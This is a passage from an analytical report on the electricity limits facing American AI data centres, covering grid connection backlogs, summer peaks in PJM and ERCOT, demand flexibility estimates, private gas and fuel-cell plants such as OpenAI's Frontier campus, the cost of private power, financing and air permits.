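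*Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, states that the slowest and most expensive upgrades are often those needed to carry power when the grid is most strained. Some utilities reported waits of seven to ten years. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait has reached seven years, according to CSIS.

Part of the delay comes from projects that will never be built, the problem Lovins pointed to in Texas. SemiAnalysis reported that requests to connect large loads now exceed 1,000 GW nationwide, and that most of them are highly speculative. That is more than the country has ever used at one time. The Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has begun to audit data centre proposals, according to the EIA (2026).

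Utilities can weed out bad applications faster than they can get transformers. In June 2024 a presidential advisory council found that new transformers took two to five years to arrive, up from less than one year in 2020, and that prices had risen by 80%. Norris and colleagues cite similar delays for high-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off faulty lines. The average wait reached 151 weeks in late 2023, and one federal power agency reported waits of up to five and a half years for the largest types. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report little improvement in 2026. They put the wait for the transformers that connect new power plants at three to four years, against a historical norm of about 18 months. They write that a utility may promise a site power in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the equipment isn't available.

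New transmission lines take longer still. They need permission from every state they cross, and one state can hold up a line that mainly benefits another. CSIS cites the Piedmont Reliability Project, a Maryland line that PJM approved to bring more power towards Northern Virginia and that has met political resistance in Maryland. Developers respond by building near existing high-capacity lines. Meta put its 2 GW site in Louisiana a few miles from a 500-kilovolt line, part of the backbone of the south-eastern grid.

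Power plants have to connect to the grid too, and many planned plants never do. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that about 57 GW of projects in PJM have passed their studies and received or signed connection agreements. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing, including 13.5 GW of gas, because they failed to get permits, equipment or finance.

Regulators have started to change the rules for connecting to the grid. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to standardise how large customers connect, according to the Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth*. FERC opened a proceeding on loads above 20 MW, and in June 2026 it approved a faster study process for new power plants in PJM, which should take about ten months. These changes shorten the paperwork but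 won't reduce the backlog at transformer factories.

### Two grids in the summer of 2026

Grid operators plan for their own regions because they can import only limited amounts from their neighbours, so spare capacity in Oregon can't supply a data centre in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards and assesses each region every year. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, NERC's 2025 long-term assessment found a risk of inadequate supply over the next decade in 13 of 23 areas. In its 2024 assessment, NERC expected total winter peak demand to grow by 21.5% over ten years, the fastest growth since the 1980s.

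PJM is the clearest case of a region running short of capacity. It buys firm capacity at auction about a year or more ahead, and its auction for 2027–28 secured about 6.5 GW too little, leaving a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%.

The margin was thin well before then. On 2 July 2026, during a heat wave, PJM's demand reached an estimated 168.2 GW, which would break a record from 2006. Micek (2026) reports for S&P Global that breakdowns had taken more than 18 GW of plants out of service, compared with about 12.8 GW on similar days in recent summers. PJM used every available generator, including some that a federal emergency order allowed to exceed their environmental permit limits. Customers whom PJM pays to cut their use in an emergency then reduced demand by about 6.1 GW, leaving an actual load of about 162 GW.

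A second federal order allowed PJM to have transmission companies cut off data centres that had backup generators. PJM warned large customers around Washington, Baltimore and Northern Virginia to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, but it never told them to switch. It might have had to do so with a few more gigawatts of data centres on the system.

Most of the extra supply that week came from fossil fuels. Coal output in PJM rose from 14.3 to 24.2 GW and gas from 43.6 to 55.0 GW, according to EPRINC (2026), an energy research group, while solar and wind together stayed at 7.5 GW.

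Texas had an easier summer despite faster growth. ERCOT's demand reached a record 91.1 GW at 6 p.m. on 22 July, 6% above the 2023 record, and solar met 32% of it, according to the EIA (2026). S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026) reported that wholesale prices stayed low, which analysts attributed partly to the new solar farms. Solar helps less later in the evening, and planners in some congested parts of Texas now give it no credit when they calculate how much firm capacity they need.

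Utility Dive reported that ERCOT's long-term forecast has peak demand reaching 154 GW by 2035. That is 69% above the 2026 record, and the forecast depends on how many of the proposed data centres developers build.

### If data centres cut their demand at the peak

Shortages occur in only a few hours, so a data centre that used less power in those hours could connect without adding to the peak. Norris and colleagues estimated how much load could join the grid on that condition, and the 76 GW figure that Ostrovsky used comes from their study.

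They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that together account for 95% of the American peak. For each region they found the highest demand in any summer hour and in any winter hour, and they assumed that the grid could serve that much again. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to switch off:

> cut in an hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal record (or zero, if the total is below the record)
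>
> share given up = all the cuts in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

For example, take a region with a summer record of 100 GW and add 5 GW of data centres. When other customers use 93 GW, the data centres run at full power. When the others use 98 GW, the total would be 103 GW, so the data centres have to drop 3 GW and can keep 2 GW. The researchers increased the new load in each region until the share given up, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit. Adding the regions together gave these totals:

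| Share of energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Most cuts would be partial. In 88% of the affected hours, on average, at least half the new load could keep running.

The calculation leaves out transmission. A new data centre could stay within its region's total and still overload local power lines, which is often why it has to wait a long time to connect. The calculation also leaves out how quickly power plants can start up and change their output. Norris and colleagues call it a first-order estimate and warn against concluding that the country can do without new plants.

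The study also notes that its estimate could be too low, partly because it leaves out the reserves that planners keep above the historical peak. But some of those reserves may be out of service when they are needed. In July 2026, the grid operator PJM needed every available plant to serve a load of 162 GW.

Regions also differ widely in how much of this total they could take. At a limit of 0.5%, PJM could take 18 GW, MISO's central grid 15 GW, and ERCOT 10 GW. CSIS expects Virginia alone to have 20 GW or more of data centres by 2030, some of which were already operating when the study was done. In Texas, average demand in the hottest week of August 2026 was 74.5 GW, about 82% of the year's record. Norris and colleagues found that regions that run this close to their peak for weeks have fewer hours with spare capacity.

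The headroom has also shrunk since the data ended in 2024, because every data centre that has since connected as an ordinary customer, with a right to full power at all hours, has used some of it.

### Have data centres agreed to this?

For most of the past two decades, few data centre operators have joined the programmes that pay customers to cut their load. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showed in 2012 that some data centres could shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Norris and colleagues say few joined because operators promise their own customers near-constant service and pay penalties if they fail, many buildings have several tenants who would all have to agree, and the payments for cutting load have been small.

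Google is an exception. It has delayed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska and the south-eastern United States, and it has signed an agreement with a Midwestern utility, according to Enlit World's *US power demand breaks peak records twice in July*.

Texas has started to impose binding conditions on data centres. By May 2026 regulators had approved two that would take power from existing plants next door. Both must cut their use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes when ERCOT tells them to (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). Since July 2026 ERCOT has also offered a more general option. A site can connect at its full size before the necessary lines exist if it lets ERCOT reduce its power use whenever the network is congested. The restriction ends when the lines are ready.

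AI companies could probably tolerate much more curtailment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its own AI data centres and has left out backup generators. A site with 99% availability can be down for about 88 hours a year, while giving up 0.25% of its energy is equivalent to 22 hours. Huang estimates that a 1 GW data centre earns $40 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of that would cost about $100 million, while waiting one more year for a connection would cost 400 times as much.

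Training suits this arrangement better than inference, because a company can pause a training run for two hours without customers noticing, while people who ask a chatbot a question at 6 p.m. expect an answer then. A site without backup generators would have to stop computing during a cut, and its operator would have to fit both the cuts and its own equipment failures into the same 88 hours a year.

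So the more likely obstacle is that utilities rarely offer an earlier connection in exchange for flexibility. A utility has to be certain that the data centre will switch off, and its planning rules have to give credit for that. PJM has argued that operators should be able to call on flexible demand through the ordinary market, not only manually in an emergency. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could easily free tens of gigawatts, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its spread.

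### Why the forecasts disagree

CSIS is the most pessimistic about the grid. It calls electricity the tightest limit on American computing capacity and says the country has effectively no spare capacity outside some regional pockets. Its main evidence is that nameplate capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010 while firm capacity has stayed flat or fallen, because solar and wind have replaced coal. It therefore concludes that each new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region. OpenAI's funding is a reason for some caution, since the company has lobbied for faster construction, but the EIA's figures support the arithmetic on firm capacity.

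*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, reaches a much less alarming result. In its higher-demand case, data centres use 14% of American electricity in 2030, up from 10% in the baseline. Existing gas and coal plants meet 55% to 85% of the additional demand by running more hours. The baseline already includes enough new solar, wind and other clean plants to cover all growth in demand and replace much of the coal that retires. The model adds little beyond that in the higher case because developers cannot get turbines or grid connections in time.

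The two studies project similar demand. CSIS cites projects that could use over 800 TWh by 2030, and Carter and colleagues' 14% of American generation would be at least 620 TWh. The studies differ mainly in what they measure. Carter and colleagues examine which plants would produce the energy over a year, and idle gas and coal plants can do that on most days. CSIS looks at what would be available in the worst hours, when those plants are already running. Both can be right, in which case the grid would have enough energy for AI over the year, but its operators would still refuse to connect the data centers.

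Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put a date on the same concern. They subtract each region's peak demand and required reserves from its firm capacity, and expect the national remainder to fall below zero by 2027. The result depends heavily on three assumptions. Their forecast of data centre construction is very high, rising from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. They give new solar and batteries little credit, and Texas's experience in July suggests this is too harsh for summer evenings, though perhaps not for winter storms. They also leave out flexible demand. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors in private power equipment, who would benefit from a shortage, but its prediction that little new gas capacity will arrive before 2028 agrees with S&P Global's.

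If data centre operators insist on full power at every hour, CSIS and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are probably right that the grid cannot keep pace this decade. If operators accept cuts for about a hundred hours a year, and utilities reward them for it, much of the gap closes and the remaining problems are mostly with local lines and transformers.

Frontier training needs less power than the AI industry as a whole. The largest training run of 2030 would draw 16 GW at the top of EPRI's range. With a 20% reserve, that requires 19 GW of firm capacity, slightly more than the United States now adds in a year. The developer would have to outbid other users for that capacity, but could find some of it outside Virginia. CSIS reports that developers of training sites are already moving to states where they can connect to the grid faster, including Louisiana and Mississippi, which previously had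 almost no data centres.

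## How does a data centre run on its own power plant?

Holbrook and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, distinguish four ways a data centre can get its power, based on whether electricity can flow in from the grid, out to it, both ways or not at all.

### Four arrangements

Most data centres take all their power from the grid and keep diesel generators for blackouts. Some newer ones leave out most of the backup. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, for example, relies on a dependable local grid and has no on-site generation for its AI chips.

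A data centre can also run on the grid and a local plant in parallel. For example, a site might need 1,000 MW and own 1,200 MW of generators. If it may import 1,000 MW, the grid can supply the whole site when the plant fails, but if it may import only 250 MW, it has to shut down three-quarters of its load. An owner might accept the lower limit because the utility then has fewer lines to reinforce, and ERCOT has a special connection category for such sites. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, part of the Stargate data centre programme it runs with Oracle and SoftBank, runs on on-site gas and grid power in parallel, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) counts 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators there.

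In an export-only arrangement, the local plant supplies the data centre and can sell its surplus to the grid, but the site has no right to buy power from the grid. If the plant stops, the data centre must stop or switch to backup. The site is still electrically part of the grid, though, so the grid's other generators help keep its power steady, which they can't do for an off-grid site.

People in the industry use these terms loosely, which makes their figures hard to compare. RaboResearch's *The sprint* (2026), from the research arm of the Dutch bank Rabobank, describes the gas plants for Meta's Louisiana campus as behind-the-meter, but Holbrook and colleagues write that the local utility, Entergy, will deliver that power over the grid.

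### Bridge power

Many owners want private generation only until the utility connects them to the grid, an arrangement the industry calls bridge power. xAI used it at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site, where RaboResearch counted up to 35 mobile gas turbines. A newer project near Midland, Texas, is due to supply 486 MW to an unnamed AI company from late 2027, and a grid connection of up to 800 MW could follow in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026).

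Once the grid connection arrives, the owner can keep the generators as backup and doesn't have to buy diesel generators, or can keep running the plant and use the grid as backup. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects plan for 99% or 99.9% availability while off the grid, which allows 88 or 9 hours without power a year. They expect about a tenth of that downtime once the projects connect. The American grid averages about 99.93% availability, or six hours without power a year.

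### The generating equipment

The table combines figures from RaboResearch, Holbrook and colleagues, and S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026). Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity. The engine efficiency follows from RaboResearch's assumed fuel use, and the others are typical values.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Delivery time | Cost per kilowatt |
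|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 400 MW or more | about 55% | 3 to 7 years | $2,300–2,500 |
| Turbine derived from a jet engine | 25–115 MW | about 37% | 1 to 2 years | varies with the delivery slot |
| Reciprocating gas engine | 0.5–20 MW | 38–43% | 1 to 2 years | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW | about 50% | from 90 days | $3,000–4,000 |
| Solar with 10-hour batteries | any size | no fuel | 1.5 to 3 years | solar $1,100–1,600, batteries about $2,100 |
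| Small modular reactor | up to a few hundred MW | about 33% | 2030s | no commercial price yet |

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a large turbine and uses the hot exhaust to boil water for a second, steam-driven turbine. This design gets the most electricity from its fuel, but utilities want the same machines, and Holbrook and colleagues report that manufacturers have no free delivery slots until after 2030. Relying on a single large plant is also risky. S&P Global uses common estimates that a plant is down for 2% of the year for breakdowns and 7% for planned maintenance, so a data centre with no other supply would be without power for 788 hours a year.

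Manufacturers also adapt jet engines to drive generators. These aeroderivative turbines reach full power in five to eight minutes, and two or three spares can cover a whole campus. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, chose them along with small industrial turbines. Buyers value quick delivery enough that they now buy and sell places in the manufacturers' queues. In the clearest public case, the buyer of a turbine slot paid 16% above the factory price, or 46% above it with all costs included.

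Reciprocating engines use pistons, as truck engines do, but are much larger. Utilities rarely want them, so data centre developers face less competition when buying them. Orders for private AI power have shifted heavily from turbines to these engines. A large campus needs hundreds of engines, and each one needs regular servicing.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They still emit carbon dioxide, but far less of the pollution that causes smog, which makes air permits easier to get. Oracle (2026) announced in April that up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators planned for Project Jupiter, its campus for OpenAI in New Mexico. The 90-day figure in the table comes from Oracle and seems unlikely to apply at that scale.

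Solar panels with batteries need no fuel and no air permit, but an off-grid site needs far more of them than its demand suggests. S&P Global calculated that a 627 MW data centre in West Texas would need about 2,700 MW of solar, because the panels would average 28.4% of their maximum output over a year and the batteries would lose a fifth of the energy passing through them. The batteries would have to deliver 903 MW for ten hours. Electricity from this system would cost $130 per megawatt-hour (MWh) before tax credits, against $61 from a combined-cycle plant. The solar and battery system would still fall short during several cloudy days in a row.

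Such a site would also be very large. Peter Perri III, an investor quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, estimated that 1 GW of solar needs about 5,000 acres and 1 GW of gas needs 40. At his rate, the panels for S&P Global's data centre would cover about 21 square miles. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a much smaller data centre in Nevada since 2025 on 12 MW of solar and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. Larger projects usually mix technologies. At a new Google site in the Texas Panhandle, wind, solar, batteries and gas together supply more than 1 GW (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*).

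Reactors would suit a data centre well because they run almost constantly, but new ones will come too late for this decade. RaboResearch expects less than 2 GW of small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections, before 2033. TerraPower has a key permit for its first plant, in Wyoming, but the plant will not sell power before the early 2030s. Large numbers of reactors will come later still, because manufacturers have to finish the first plants before they can build many copies.

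Owners can restart a closed reactor sooner than they can build a new one because the building and most of the machinery already exist. The three American candidates are Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) and Duane Arnold in Iowa. They total about 2.2 GW, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. All three feed the public grid, so they add to national supply but don't solve a particular data centre's connection problem.

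### Shackelford County: 620 engines for 1.4 GW

OpenAI's off-grid campus, called Frontier, is in Shackelford County, Texas, about 20 kilometres from the Abilene site. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that OpenAI concluded it could build giant sites quickly only with its own power plants. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, Oracle will own the chips, and VoltaGrid will run the power plant.

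Published counts of the engines differ. SemiAnalysis reported more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* uses the air permit application, which lists up to 250 engines of 3.22 MW and 370 of 4.80 MW, for a maximum of 620 engines and 2.58 GW. Texas granted the permit in November 2026, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

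The computers will draw up to 1.4 GW. Cooling and electrical losses raise this by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, using Epoch AI's multipliers:

| | Efficient cooling (× 1.2) | Ordinary cooling (× 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Power the site needs | 1.68 GW | 1.96 GW |
| Surplus with 500 engines of 4.25 MW | 0.45 GW (26%) | 0.17 GW (8%) |
| Surplus with the 620 permitted engines | 0.90 GW (54%) | 0.62 GW (32%) |

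Epoch AI projected 2 GW for the campus in April 2026, which fits the right-hand column if the figure is for facility power. RaboResearch treats surplus capacity of 40% to 65% as standard for private gas plants, so the permitted fleet is not excessive.

Maintenance uses up part of the surplus. Engines of this type need a major overhaul after 60,000 to 80,000 running hours, or every 7.5 to 10 years at 8,000 hours a year. A fleet of 620 therefore needs 62 to 83 major overhauls a year, more than one a week. Smaller overhauls come several times as often. If 9% of the engines were out of service at any time, which is S&P Global's figure for a combined-cycle plant, the 620 engines could still deliver 2.35 GW. The 500 engines could deliver only 1.93 GW, slightly too little with ordinary cooling.

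With so many small engines, the site can tolerate the breakdown of any one of them, but surplus engines do not help when a single fault, such as a gas supply failure, stops them all. Frontier would burn 340 to 390 million cubic feet of gas a day at the rate Holbrook and colleagues give for another Texas campus, which is 150 million cubic feet a day for 750 MW of engines. A site that depends on one pipeline needs a second supply or stored fuel to survive an interruption. Very hot days can also reduce the power of every engine at once, just when cooling needs the most electricity. After a complete shutdown, the site has no grid to help it restart, so the application includes 20 diesel generators to power the pumps and controls until the first gas engines run.

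The campus was not yet running in November 2026. Oracle (2025) first scheduled delivery of one building for the second half of 2026. By June 2026, Oracle was promising first delivery in the first half of 2027 and reported that 115 MW of power was already available (*From the Q4 earnings call*, 2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) found no computers online in July. Allowing six months after construction to install and test equipment, it estimates that the first building will open in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028.

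On 10 September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that operations would start "imminently". That month, Oracle's joint chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said only that Frontier was the company's next gigawatt-scale campus and was "progressing well", according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, published in November, described the site as still under construction, with all ten buildings going up at once. So no one has yet shown that the engine fleet can power a large training run.

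### Keeping the power steady without a grid

On a public grid, thousands of generators share every change in demand. An off-grid plant has to absorb each change alone.

Engines and turbines supply alternating current, and the speed of their generators sets its frequency, which is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in the United States. If the computers suddenly draw less power than the engines produce, the extra energy speeds up the generators and the frequency rises. If the computers draw more, the generators slow down. In the first moments, before the controls react, the frequency changes at this rate:

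> change in hertz per second = 60 × power imbalance ÷ (2 × H × capacity of the running generators)

H measures inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to keep their speed. It is the number of seconds for which their rotational energy could supply their full output. If 200 MW of computing stops at once on a grid with 80 GW of generators running and an H of 4 seconds, the frequency rises by only 0.02 hertz per second. At an off-grid site with 2 GW of engines and an H of 1 second, it rises by 3 hertz per second. Without correction, it would go from 60 to 63 hertz within a second, high enough for many generators to disconnect to protect themselves.

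Engine controls respond by changing the fuel supply, but this takes time. Batteries can start absorbing or supplying power within a few hundredths of a second, which gives the engines time to adjust.

Training also causes rapid power swings, because thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then exchange their results at the same moment, using much less power during the exchange. According to Holbrook and colleagues, this made demand at Colossus 1 jump by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. The long shaft that joins a turbine to its generator can twist back and forth slightly, like a stiff spring, at certain natural frequencies. Power swings near one of those frequencies make the twisting grow, which wears out the shaft over time. xAI installed a first batch of Tesla batteries with 150 MW of power to absorb the swings.

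Each swing involves very little energy. A 20 MW swing that lasts a sixth of a second is 3.3 megajoules, less than one kilowatt-hour. The equipment that smooths it therefore needs to be powerful and fast, but doesn't need to store much energy. Large flywheels can smooth the swings, and so can supercapacitors, which charge and discharge almost instantly. Batteries cost more for the same power, but they can also keep the site running for the minutes it takes to start a spare turbine. Liberty Energy, which builds private plants, told investors in July 2026 that its data centre clients install batteries with about half the power of their gas plants, on average. At that ratio, Frontier would need about 1.3 GW of batteries.

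Swings in output also affect pollution. Modern gas turbines emit much more nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide when they run below roughly half of their full output, or below about 35% with upgrades. A training run that often pushes them below that level could cause the plant to violate its air permit.

Short circuits are another problem. When a cable fails, current surges through the fault, and a circuit breaker detects the surge and disconnects that part of the site. Engines and turbines can briefly push five to ten times their normal current into a fault, which a breaker can easily detect. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells feed the site through electronics that limit their current to about 1.2 to 2 times normal. A rise that small may be indistinguishable from ordinary variation and fail to trip the breaker, so the fault can keep damaging equipment.

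Owners of such sites can add synchronous condensers, which are generators that spin without an engine to drive them. They supply the surge of current that breakers need, and their spinning mass slows changes in frequency. Builders often attach a flywheel for more inertia. Gas engines already provide much of this current and inertia, which is one reason they are easier to run off-grid than solar panels or fuel cells.

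Fuel cells also cannot change their output quickly, so Bloom Energy, the main supplier, pairs them with supercapacitors. Holbrook and colleagues put the ratio at about two megawatts of supercapacitors for every three of fuel cells, but this figure comes from industry contacts and may not be exact. At that ratio, Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest installation so far has 58 MW.

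### Is private power worth the price?

Holbrook and colleagues argue that private power is an easy decision. A plant costs about $5 billion per GW of IT power. Inference on that gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year at gross margins above 90%, so the plant pays for itself in 20 days. SemiAnalysis sells data about the private power market, so independent figures are a useful check.

The $5 billion is credible for gas engines. At RaboResearch's prices, the 2.58 GW of engines at Frontier would cost $4.4 to $5.2 billion, or $3.1 to $3.7 billion per GW of IT power, which leaves some money for batteries and a gas pipeline. Fuel cells for Project Jupiter's 1.3 GW would cost more, between $5.7 and $7.5 billion per GW.

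The revenue estimate of $100 billion a year per GW is harder to believe, because it assumes that customers pay full prices for as much computing as a gigawatt can supply. Huang estimated $40 billion. OpenAI has agreed to pay more than $150 billion for its computing at Frontier and Project Jupiter, which together will have 2.7 GW of IT power. That is about $56 billion per GW over the life of the contracts. If OpenAI could rely on $100 billion a year per GW, it would recover its payments in about seven months. Competitors usually push prices down before a business can earn such returns for long.

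Private power can be worthwhile without such high revenue, because electricity is a small part of the cost. In the table, a site uses 1.3 GW in total for each gigawatt of IT power, or 11.4 TWh a year.

| Cost per GW of IT power | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips, building and other capital costs, from Epoch AI's estimate for Frontier | $38 billion |
| Private gas plant, from SemiAnalysis | $5 billion |
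| Private electricity, including the cost of the plant, from RaboResearch | $1.1–1.9 billion a year |
| Grid electricity, from RaboResearch | $1.0–1.1 billion a year |

RaboResearch puts the price of private power at $100 to $165 per MWh and grid power at $90 to $95. Fuel is less than half of the private price. At RaboResearch's gas prices of $4.00 to $4.50 per million British thermal units, engines burn $32 to $41 of gas per MWh, or $0.4 to $0.5 billion a year in this example. A combined-cycle plant would save about $0.1 billion of that a year, so efficiency is a weak reason to wait years for one. Most of the remaining price is the cost of the plant and its spare capacity, which RaboResearch spreads over ten years.

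Private power therefore costs at most $0.85 billion a year more than grid power, or $8.5 billion over ten years. Suppose it lets the data centre open two years earlier. Recovering the $38 billion of capital costs over five years takes $7.6 billion a year, and grid power brings the total to $8.7 billion. To earn back the extra $8.5 billion in the two additional years, the site must make a profit of about $4.3 billion a year, which requires annual revenue of about $13 billion. This estimate leaves out staff and interest, but it is a third of Huang's figure and about an eighth of SemiAnalysis's. If the chips have already arrived and would otherwise sit idle, the owner pays for them either way, so the site needs even less revenue to make up the extra cost.

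So SemiAnalysis is probably right to recommend paying for speed, even if it greatly underestimates the payback period. Paying for speed would not be worthwhile if revenue per gigawatt fell close to the cost of the hardware, but then the data centre would hardly be worth building on grid power either. The choice is less clear when the utility's delay is only a few months.

The 20-day payback also does not apply to training, because a training run brings in money only later, if the finished model sells. For a developer that has already decided to train, the $5 billion plant adds about 13% to the $38 billion of other capital costs. A company may gladly pay that to release a model a year earlier.

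Bridge power costs more per MWh because the plant has less time to earn back its cost. A $5 billion plant costs about $44 per MWh before fuel over ten years, but about $146 over three. The owner can recover some of the cost by selling the engines or keeping them as backup. Being off-grid adds the risk that demand for AI falls. A plant with a grid connection could then sell its electricity to someone else, but Frontier's engines have no other customer unless VoltaGrid moves them or connects the site to the grid.

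## How many private power plants have been built, and what holds the others up?

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 GW of private power plants for American data centres, and about 4 GW was running. The most detailed public counts come from Cleanview, a research firm that finds projects in permits, company filings and satellite images. Early in 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* listed 46 sites with 56 GW. The second edition, by the firm's chief executive, Michael Thomas, listed 59 sites with about 90 GW in June. Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* reported a total of 97 GW at about 60 sites by August, and Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (2026) put it above 100 GW in October.

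SemiAnalysis has a different figure, 75 GW, because it counts only generators that manufacturers have binding orders for and that Holbrook and colleagues can trace to a particular AI site. Cleanview counts every generator a developer proposes, including those for projects with no customer. Developers placed about 20 GW of the orders SemiAnalysis counts in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

Orders are better evidence than plans, but outsiders can't check most of the 75 GW. In June, Thomas could identify the manufacturer for only about 27 GW of permitted or installed equipment. Some developers order machines before they apply for a permit, which would explain part of the gap. SemiAnalysis also relies on industry contacts.

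The figures for running plants also measure different things. Holbrook and colleagues expect private plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity by the end of 2026, while Cleanview counts generator capacity. OpenAI's Frontier campus has 2.58 GW of permitted engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity, and Project Jupiter would have 2.45 GW of fuel cells for 1.3 GW, or about 1.85 GW of generators per gigawatt of IT capacity. At that ratio, SemiAnalysis's 75 GW of orders would power about 40 GW of IT capacity.

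Thomas divided the June total by how far each project had got:

| Status in June 2026 | Sites | Generating capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 37% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2% |

By October, operating capacity had nearly doubled to almost 4 GW, and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled to a little over 4 GW. Each is about 4% of planned capacity. Part of the increase may come from better counting. The October tracker covers more than 100 plants, and one of the largest now running, at Novva's data centre in West Jordan, Utah, had received almost no press coverage.

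Few of the projects have had time to succeed or fail, because developers announced 92% of the June total after the start of 2025. Forecasts are therefore a more useful benchmark than the 4% share. In June Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running by the end of the year, and developers had passed that by October.

Private power is still a small part of the industry. In November, 65 GW of American data centres were operating and another 58 GW were under construction, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. Developers tend to start building a data centre well before its power plant. In June, they were building campuses that would need about 7.8 GW of private generators, but only 1.1 GW of those generators were under construction.

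### Finance and Fermi America

A developer can hold a place in the queue for grid power for a few million dollars at most. A private plant for a gigawatt site costs billions, and equipment manufacturers want deposits years before the plant earns anything. According to Holbrook and colleagues, developers get stuck because lenders want to see a long contract with a reliable customer, but customers want a credible design and opening date before they sign, and the developer can't offer a date until it has paid for its place in the manufacturer's queue.

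Fermi America has been stuck there. It plans a campus called Project Matador near Amarillo, Texas, with up to 17 GW of generation, more than twice the capacity of the largest American power plant. Four nuclear reactors would supply 4.5 GW of that, but they are years away from permits, and the first 2 GW would all burn gas. Fermi has bought three used gas turbines and a steam turbine from an industrial site in New Jersey, which could produce a little over 200 MW together, and six unused turbines with 478 MW that another company had ordered for a different project. All of these turbines together would supply about a third of the first 2 GW and 4% of the whole plan.

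In June 2026, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported that satellite images had shown no noticeable building work on Fermi's project for months, although Fermi's website describes the project as under construction. Fermi had not signed a tenant, so it could not raise the money to build.

Other developers have overcome these obstacles in three ways. xAI built its own plant for its own use, probably with its shareholders' money. Some construction firms sell a finished data centre with the plant included, commonly for more than $20 billion per GW. In the third arrangement, the customer signs one contract with a data centre company and another with a power company such as VoltaGrid, which owns the engines and guarantees the supply. The customer then risks paying for a finished power plant while the data centre is late, or the reverse.

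A rich guarantor also helps developers borrow. Nexus Data Centers is building a campus south of Dallas for Anthropic, with a 1.6 GW private power plant. Cleanview cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google guaranteed Anthropic's payments for rent and power, which helped Nexus borrow $15 billion. Google would receive about a fifth of the project in return.

### Air permits

A gas-burning plant needs an air permit from the state or county, mostly under federal rules. Regulators start with the plant's potential to emit, the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year. For gas plants, the pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and carbon monoxide.

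A plant is a major source if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant, or 100 tons if it is a combined-cycle plant. Its owner has to fit the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air, usually supply a year of monitoring data, and wait at least 30 days for public comments. The law gives the regulator up to a year to decide after the application is complete. The threshold is much lower in places with bad air. In Dallas and Houston it is 25 tons, and a developer above it must also pay other polluters in the area to cut their emissions by more than the new plant will add.

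Large sites reach 250 tons quickly, even with good controls:

> tons a year = capacity in MW × 8,760 hours × grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour ÷ 907

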